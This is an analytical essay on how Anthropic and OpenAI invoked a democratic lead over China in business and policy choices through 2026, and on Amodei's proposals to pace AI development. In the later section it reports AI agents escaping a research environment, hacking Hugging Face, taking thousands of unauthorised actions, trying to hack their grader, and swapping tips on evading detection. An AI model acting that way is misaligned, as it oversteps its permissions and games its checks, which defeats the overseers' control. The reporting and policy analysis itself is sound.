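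A company that believes the democratic-lead argument should turn down profitable business that strengthens autocracies. It should also set limits for democracies, because their lead is worth much less if they copy their rivals' methods. A company that uses the argument for convenience will cite it to get contracts, power lines or rules that hurt competitors, and ignore it when following it would mean losing a customer or an investor.

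| Choice | If the company believes the argument | If it uses the argument only where it pays |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-owned company wants to buy | Refuse, even if the sale is legal | Sell unless the law forbids it |
| The American government wants to use AI in ways that threaten democracy | Refuse | Agree |
| A chip supplier opposes export controls | Support the controls anyway | Support them only if they hurt competitors more than the quarrel costs |
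| An autocracy offers money or a site for data centres | Accept only if the autocracy gains no power over the AI | Accept |

### Turning away Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes this as the first time a major American AI company had publicly barred customers over their ownership. An executive told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic wanted to make it harder for Beijing to use its technology for military and intelligence purposes, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). RTÉ quotes the executive as putting the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Hughes (2025), in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups*, reported that Anthropic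 expected some of the business to go to its rivals.

That was a lot of money for Anthropic at the time. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, so at that pace a loss of $200 million a year would have been about 9% of its annual sales. But it could afford the loss, since it announced a $13 billion funding round the same week. At its early 2026 sales pace, $200 million was only about 0.6% of annual sales.

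The figures come only from Anthropic, which had reason to make the sacrifice sound large. In February 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) put the sum at "several hundred million dollars", without explaining why it had grown. A lawyer told AFP that the immediate commercial effect might be modest.

The ban also had commercial benefits. Having fewer Chinese-owned customers probably reduced distillation of Claude. The lost revenue also helped Anthropic in Washington, where Amodei cited it as proof that the company had acted against its own short-term interest to defend America's lead.

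Still, OpenAI faced much the same choice and kept selling to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. If Anthropic's ban had plainly been good business, OpenAI would have had a reason to copy it.

### Two limits on the American military

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By Amodei's account, it was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Pentagon then insisted that its AI suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their models.

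Amodei gave different reasons for his two refusals. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and he argued that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He had proposed a ban on such surveillance a month earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

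His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current AI is too unreliable to run them. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day, and he had offered to help make the technology more reliable. A manufacturer worried only about accidents and lawsuits might have refused for the same reason, so this refusal is weaker evidence of concern for democracy.

The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, that order would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and computing power to Anthropic. OpenAI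 announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation applied only when they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, and that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Yet Anthropic has said that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both statements could be true, because frightened customers may leave even when the law doesn't require it. But Anthropic wanted to reassure customers in March, and its lawsuit against the government gives it a reason to emphasise its losses.

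Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

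On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing authorised tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

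The majority's concern is related to a fair objection to Anthropic's conduct, which is that a company that wants democracies to lead should perhaps let elected governments decide how to use AI within the law. Altman hinted at this in March when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms (Fortune, 2026). Amodei answered that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and he offered to keep providing Claude at nominal cost during the switch. His answer would be weaker if only Anthropic had a suitable model, because refusing to sell would then amount to a veto, but OpenAI's deal suggests that the Pentagon had an alternative.

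The refusal also brought Anthropic good publicity. Fans chalked messages of encouragement outside its headquarters, according to Semafor, and many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position. Such support helps Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for researchers. Some of the later damage came from the quarrel rather than the refusal itself. Semafor reports that the White House was looking for a way to calm the dispute until someone leaked a memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and Trump. He later apologised for its tone.

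But publicity is a poor explanation for the decision. When Amodei refused, he knew that the Pentagon had threatened to designate Anthropic a risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to remove the limits. Anthropic could have agreed and kept a valuable customer. The refusal on surveillance is Anthropic's strongest evidence that it accepts limits on how democracies use AI even when those limits harm its own interests.

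### Chip controls and a powerful supplier

Amodei's support for export controls is a less reliable test. Nvidia sells chips to Anthropic and has invested in it, yet Amodei likened Nvidia's sales in China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Few companies talk about a supplier that way. In principle, an annoyed supplier could give a customer worse terms or make it wait longer for chips.

But Anthropic also gains from the controls. They slow Chinese competitors whose models are cheaper than Claude, and chips that Nvidia can't sell in China may go to American buyers. If the controls delay a Chinese rival by even a few months, they could easily be worth more to Anthropic than Nvidia's goodwill. OpenAI would gain in the same way, but it went quiet on the issue for much of 2026. Anthropic's steady support is some evidence that it is sincere, but a company that cared only about its market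 share could have asked for the same controls.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

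Officials said they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which were meant to keep users from the hacking abilities it shared with Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. Lawfare found it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export.

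Some critics thought Anthropic had invited the order. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that calls its product "a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it sooner or later (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The *Financial Times* counted words about risk, regulation or restrictions in both companies' statements that year and found 5 per 1,000 words at Anthropic and 0.6 at OpenAI (Ars Technica, 2026, *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban*).

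The count doesn't show that the warnings caused the order, and the administration was already hostile to Anthropic. But Girnus has a point about the logic. Amodei wrote that month that Mythos Preview proved AI had strategic consequences for nations, and he wanted governments to deny outsiders access to the AI supply chain. An official who agreed could reasonably ask why foreigners should be allowed to use the model itself.

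The order still conflicted with Anthropic's version of the argument, in which democracies would share AI. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, was baffled that the government wanted to sell advanced chips to China but keep the best American models from Britain. Gary Marcus warned that Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories might go home.

The two models were back within three weeks, and Anthropic's direct losses may have been modest. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the models were expensive to run and that Anthropic had included them in subscriptions at no extra charge for the first two weeks, so the government in effect cut short a subsidy. The lasting damage was that foreign customers had seen the US government switch off an American model overnight. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics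 research centre, told Axios that this was "a big advantage to open models", many of which are Chinese. The US government can therefore weaken America's position in the market by treating AI as a strategic asset.

To get its models back online, Anthropic promised to work with the government on how it releases future ones and to report security risks and malicious use. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic would also give federal authorities new models to test before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for judging weaknesses in safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that a continuing fight with the administration could have obstructed Anthropic's planned share sale.

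Anthropic did not choose this setback, so enduring it is little evidence of sincerity. Its response is slightly stronger evidence, because the statement announcing the shutdown repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. Anthropic could easily have dropped that position on the day the government blocked Anthropic's models. The promises that followed are harder to interpret, because a company could have made them on principle or simply to get its product back on sale.

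### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025, two months before the ban on Chinese-owned customers, Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Wired* obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared it with his earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Amodei acknowledged that the investment would "enrich dictators", which he called a real downside and said he was not thrilled about. But he wrote that never letting a bad person profit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

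A $1 billion investment in Anthropic at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion would have been worth up to $2.5 billion by May, when investors valued the company at $965 billion.

The best defence of the plan is that investors can supply money without gaining control. A small shareholder gets a share of the profits but can't access Claude's weights or order Anthropic to help a secret police force. The company's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold most of the formal power. A democratic lead also requires expensive computing, so money from an autocracy could in theory help democracies stay ahead of China.

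Investors don't need votes to have influence, which weakens this defence. A company that expects to ask the same fund for more money next year will hesitate to criticise the government that owns the fund. The defence would also justify taking money from almost any investor who accepted a small enough stake. Amodei admitted the conflict more frankly than most chief executives would, but in a message meant only for employees.

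### Anthropic's gains and losses

The argument also helped Anthropic win Pentagon work on classified networks, because the company could present itself as sharing the government's aims. Even after the designation, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences". The controls Anthropic supported hurt its Chinese competitors, and the ban on Chinese-owned customers made its loyalty harder to question.

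Despite these gains, Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers and its refusal on surveillance are hard to explain as business decisions. OpenAI kept those customers, and it made a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic lost its own. A company that cited democracy only when doing so was profitable would probably have acted more like OpenAI in both cases. Anthropic may have been betting that a reputation for principle would be worth more in the long run, and its revenue did grow rapidly in 2026, but the bet looked much riskier in February than it does in hindsight.

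The Gulf memo suggests a limit to what Anthropic would give up for its principle. It gave up customers it could replace, but it compromised on the principle to get the capital it needed to build frontier models. The dispute with the Pentagon is a partial exception, since Hegseth's order could have cut Anthropic off from the companies that supply its computing power. Amodei may not have expected the government to go that far.

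### OpenAI in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI not only took money from the Gulf but also announced Stargate UAE in May 2025. The project is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the American government described as the largest of its kind outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). OpenAI said the site could serve up to half the world's population and that the Emirates would be the first country to offer ChatGPT nationwide. It thanked Trump for making the agreement possible.

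OpenAI reconciled the Emirates project with a democratic lead by treating partnership with America as the test of whether a project supported that lead. It presented the Emirates as an ally that would build on American technology, and wanted its programme to create a "democratically powered AI network". When it launched the programme two weeks earlier, it had promised to offer countries an alternative to AI that authoritarian governments use to consolidate power. Yet its announcement of the project sets no conditions on how the Emirati government may use the technology.

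The partnership has since moved into government. On 2 November 2026 Altman was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements, described in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). One uses OpenAI's models to check applications for permits and certificates against the emirate's rules, and has started with food imports. Officials make the final decisions, and each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it. Another agreement will help Mubadala, a state investment fund, analyse investments. OpenAI also signed a five-year deal to supply its models to government, businesses and schools.

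Abu Dhabi wants to be the world's first "AI-native" government. Using AI to check food permits isn't repressive, and traceable decisions could make officials less arbitrary, but the same capabilities could help a state search its records for critics. Altman praised the emirate for setting "a bold, global standard". It would have been harder for him to say what OpenAI would do if the emirate used its models against dissidents.

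OpenAI may gain a great deal of money. The Emirates agreed in 2025 to invest in its American data centres, and by November 2026 Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20–30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Anthropic had wanted Gulf money too, but OpenAI is also placing computing power in the region and helping to run government services there, which gives its hosts more influence over how people use AI.

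The site is also a physical risk. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Emirates now planned to replace the single campus with smaller sites, some of them underground. The campus was to stand beside an air base used by American forces. A country that wants a secure lead in AI might hesitate to put so many advanced chips there, though moving them elsewhere would give Gulf states a reason to buy from China.

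OpenAI has lost little by making the democratic-lead argument. Its renewed support for chip controls in November 2026 may annoy Nvidia, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, stands to gain if the controls slow its Chinese competitors. It has gained the Pentagon deal, Emirati capital, Chinese-owned customers in Singapore and the government's help with data centres at home and abroad.

OpenAI may still be sincere despite that imbalance. It argues that democracies win by getting as many countries as possible to use American AI, and if that is right, every sale helps. But a company with no interest in democracy would make the same sales. OpenAI could distinguish itself from such a company by turning down a rich government that wanted to use its models to tighten control over its people. Its own definition of democratic AI seems to require it to do so.

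## September–December 2026: slowing down without letting China lead

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that the AI industry must slow down, and Altman agreed with him within three hours. Both men had spent years telling governments that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI, and neither withdrew that argument. Amodei used it to limit the slowdown, arguing that American companies could give up no more than their lead over China.

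### The summer before the essay

Three months earlier, Anthropic still doubted that one company could achieve much by stopping. In June its Anthropic Institute published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thought a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. Downes (2026) quotes these words at second hand in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in February, when it dropped its promise to stop even if others did not.

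In July OpenAI disclosed that its *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks alone, had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) describes hundreds of agents breaking out of a research environment and taking thousands of unauthorised actions. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers later found an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about. Rogue agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for evading restrictions and detection. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

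Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote in a post that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 172 million views when *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced it. Hubinger, who had defended Anthropic over Claude 3, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

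Other employees wanted a slowdown but did not resign. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that nearly 1,400 people at frontier companies signed a statement asking for the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei linked to the statement in his essay and took the essay's title from that phrase.

### Two reasons and three steps

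In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind "over the last few months". AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought this process could move faster than people could understand and control the results.

His other reason was the Hugging Face breach. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He noted that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

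Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body such as METR roughly the access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Nolan reports that its evaluators may publish without the company's editorial control.
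2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with those that suit everybody, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

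He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when campaigners called for a pause. It "made little sense" then, he wrote, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so looking for such dangers in them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models a "gold mine" for this research and said an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk.

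This explanation fits *Core views*, where Anthropic argued that the worst dangers might appear only in very capable models. It is also compatible with Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony, where he said a slowdown might be necessary as a side effect of strict safety tests. It does less to explain why he wrote in January 2026 that even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", since researchers already had models worth studying by then. If new evidence changed his mind after January, it must have been the faster progress and the summer's incidents.

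Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, posted "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks and promised evaluators the same access. He gave no figure or date for slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Mok thought the messages "almost seem coordinated". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) also describes Anthropic as a major customer for Musk's data centres.

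### The lead as a budget

The third step was the hardest, because Amodei did not expect China to slow down just because American companies did. He wrote that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S ..." (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If American companies slowed by more than that lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

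He therefore wanted to lengthen the lead. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres outside China. A longer lead would allow more time for safety at home, and according to The Patriot Post's summary, he also expected it to give time to negotiate with Beijing from a position of strength.

Amodei thus combined two rationales that had conflicted. In 2023 Anthropic had practised restraint to avoid speeding up AI, and by May 2026 it was urging governments to secure a lead. In the September 2026 essay, he argued that a lead makes restraint possible and asked companies to start using it for that purpose. He had hinted at this in 2023, when he told senators that controls on the supply chain would give America "breathing room". In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that if America were two years ahead,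 it might use six months of that lead to make its own AI safe.

Amodei supported the limit by arguing that if China led, its projects would run the risks of losing control that American companies "are carefully preventing", and that if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds this "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks which capabilities the lead concerns and how a slightly better model would turn into military power. He also accuses Amodei of assuming, whenever the subject is China, that AI will obey governments. The passage he quotes partly answers that charge, because Amodei considers both a China that loses control of its AI and one that keeps it. The argument is weakest in its claim about American companies, because an American company's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and that breach was one of Amodei's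 two reasons for writing.

### How much time the lead can buy

Suppose America leads by eight months of progress. Its companies slow to half speed while China's continue as before, so the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 16 months. In that time the American companies make eight months of progress, which puts them eight months behind where they would have been. At three-quarters speed the lead lasts 32 months, and they again end up eight months behind. However they spread the slowdown, the total delay can't exceed their original lead without putting them behind China.

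| American lead at the start | How long it lasts at half speed | How long it lasts at three-quarters speed | Total delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 24 months |

Estimates of general ability made in 2026 put America's lead over China at three to eight months. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, which would require a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic said in May that America might lock in a lead of that size if it acted at once, so his plan is consistent in theory, but it relies on a lead that America does not yet have. Using all of that lead would also leave the two countries level, which Anthropic has called dangerous. If America used only a quarter of its lead, as in Amodei's example to ChinaTalk, a lead of three to eight months would allow a delay of roughly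 three to nine weeks.

This calculation could be too pessimistic. If Chinese laboratories depend on distillation as much as Anthropic says, they will slow down when American models improve more slowly, and each month of lead will allow a delay of more than a month. American companies may also have a longer lead in models they have not released. But even on generous assumptions, a delay of a year or two seems to require China's cooperation or much more effective chip controls.

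### A speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the principles at length.

| Principle | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
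| Testing and auditing | Submit models to compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access that employees have |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Hold back models that cross certain thresholds of capability until safety and security have improved to match |

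Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block the release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure. Under his proposal, states could go further than the federal law in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm it caused. In 2025 OpenAI had asked for protection from state rules in return for voluntary tests.

The speed limit is the most original of the five. Amodei wanted to prevent what he called full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without any person intervening or understanding. He did not want to ban the use of AI for routine parts of AI research, such as writing code to filter data, which companies have long done. A waiting period gives people time to study each new model before it helps make another. Research can continue in the meantime because engineers still have the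 previous model to work with.

Lifland's group estimated that if companies adopted a wait of 60 to 90 days in January 2027 and applied it to every improvement, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise and take over nearly all office work about 3.5 to 5 months later. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Both delays would fit within an eight-month lead, but a three-month lead would not cover the longer one. America could therefore probably adopt the speed limit without an agreement with China and still keep its lead, although the delay would be well short of the year or two that Amodei had in mind.

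The fifth principle would hold every company to something close to the promise that Anthropic dropped in February. Proposing it is the kind of lobbying that Williams and Freund had found lacking. Lifland's group would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Judging whether a model's safeguards match its abilities takes considerable discretion, as Anthropic found when its tests gave ambiguous results.

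A week later, in a post on 6 December, Amodei wrote that the United States should not pause AI development unless China did too. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the pause would have to be global and verifiable. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he rated the chance of China joining as "very low" but thought America should try. He thought it more realistic that democracies would adopt safety rules and hold China back with export controls, while China limited its own AI because it threatened the Communist Party. He thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two, the same amount of time he had hoped in September to gain from slowing down.

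### Trump and Beijing say no

President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down the same weekend the first essay appeared. He said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said "we could put guardrails", but blamed "very negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) agreed with him that winning matters. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had argued a month earlier that delaying American models "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership.

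A month is a large part of a three-month lead, but Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls to lengthen that lead. The objection also depends on the assumption that whoever builds the best AI will control it, which the summer's incidents had put in doubt. The administration has since moved some way towards Amodei's position. By his account, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

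Beijing objected that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei openly sought to widen the American lead while accepting that pacing would eventually need China's help. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

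Both descriptions are accurate. An American official could answer that China has no reason to negotiate if it expects to catch up anyway, so pressure has to come first. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) favours using the threat of throttling to get an agreement, but argues that China will never accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. Amodei has not said what he would offer instead. In November he still wanted to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If America will not relax the controls in exchange for an agreement, China gains little from signing one.

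Singer thinks Beijing's refusal probably reflects the current rivalry and may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Amodei relies on a similar hope for the outcome he considers more realistic. A government that fears losing control of its country has a reason to restrain AI even without a treaty, though it would probably restrict its citizens' use before its army's.

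### Free to slow down already

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to shape the rules for their own benefit) or an election-season trick.

Antitrust law gives the companies a partial answer. Competitors who agreed to limit what they build could break it, and Leicht says some people think the president could use it to stop them. But no law prevents a single company from training its next model more slowly. The obstacle is that rivals would overtake it, as Anthropic had said in June. That is an honest reason to ask for a law that binds everyone, but it also shows that when Amodei wrote, Anthropic was not willing to fall behind in order to slow frontier development.

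Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he says but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that it saw a market of more than $30 trillion.

By contrast, Altman said that weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This was a smaller sacrifice than it may seem, since private investors were still willing to fund OpenAI. In Anthropic's defence, selling shares does not train a model, and the founders' voting control means that new shareholders can't order them to speed up. The November sale is still troubling because the money is for computing. The computing commitments that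 Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's securities filing equal about 25 years of sales at the pace of the first half of 2026. A company with such bills has to keep growing very fast, and a long slowdown could ruin it.

Karpf also doubted the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires them and can punish the bank. Without legal force, Karpf wrote, the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in fraud. He argued that evaluators would depend on Anthropic if its backers paid them well, and would soon apply for jobs there if nobody did. Amodei's November proposal addresses the first part of this objection, because it would make the evaluators compulsory, but it leaves open who would pay them. *Okay, But Who Should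 Pace the Frontier?*, from Karpf's newsletter (2026), argued that companies would slow down on their own if the law held them liable whenever their products hacked a website.

### The case for pausing first

The AI Futures Project made the opposite objection. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show Beijing that America is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

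The plan addresses The Patriot Post's objection that America would have to hold back before it knew whether China would do the same. One country has to go first, and a pause that ends if talks fail can set America back by no more than the length of the pause. But a lead of three to eight months would leave negotiators very little time. The American and Soviet governments began their first talks on limiting long-range missiles in 1969 and didn't sign an agreement until 1972.

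Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in November, adding that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He and Lifland disagree most about how long the safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, a longer lead and some caution in Beijing might nearly provide that time. If it takes ten years, no proposed lead would be long enough, and a treaty is still the best option despite its poor odds. Amodei has given no detailed public estimate that would settle this, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence counts in favour of the longer figure.

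### What Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed

By December Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, delayed a pretraining run by six weeks, and adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before using new models to help build their successors. Lifland's group estimates that the wait would postpone the automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that of nearly all office work by about four, if Anthropic kept it up until then. Because research continued during the six weeks, the pretraining delay set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days in the group's model, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low.

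Anthropic's filing allows a rough guess at the cost. Its sales grew about 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If they kept growing at that rate and depended entirely on better models, a delay of two to three days would reduce sales by about 1.4–2.1%, or $230–350 million at the sales level of the first half of 2026. A delay of two to four weeks would reduce them by 10–18%. These figures are probably too high, since Anthropic can also grow by selling existing models to new customers. They suggest that the company has given up little so far, but its waiting period would become a real sacrifice if it kept the rule for years and rivals did not adopt it.

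OpenAI had slowed Astra in August, before Amodei's essay, and promised to admit evaluators. Neither company's caution has been obvious to customers. By early December Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, which scored higher on Raschka's index than September's Fable 5.1. Amodei had warned in the essay that progress would "still seem fast".

The evidence he cited came before the change, but several other things could also explain the date. Coxon had resigned four days earlier, staff were signing a statement, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. Some members of Congress wanted to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Altman's position was at least somewhat older, because he had been discussing tools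 for pacing with the White House since late July.

The new argument is more sensitive to evidence than the old one. When Anthropic argued only for a lead, strong and weak Chinese results both supported the same policy. Now a longer lead is a reason to slow down more, so anyone can ask what Anthropic will do if the lead grows. But there is no agreed way to measure the lead, and a company that prefers not to slow down can always cite the lowest estimate.

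Amodei was also more open about this change than about most of the earlier ones. In September he wrote that he had become convinced of something new. In November he admitted that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field", a drawback Anthropic had stressed in 2023 and left out when it launched Claude 3. He conceded in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that a company that can set an example from second place has less excuse for racing to be first. Amodei made his views look steadier than they were on one point. He wrote that he "continue[d] to think" a pause infeasible, which is true, but in January he had also called any substantial slowdown infeasible.
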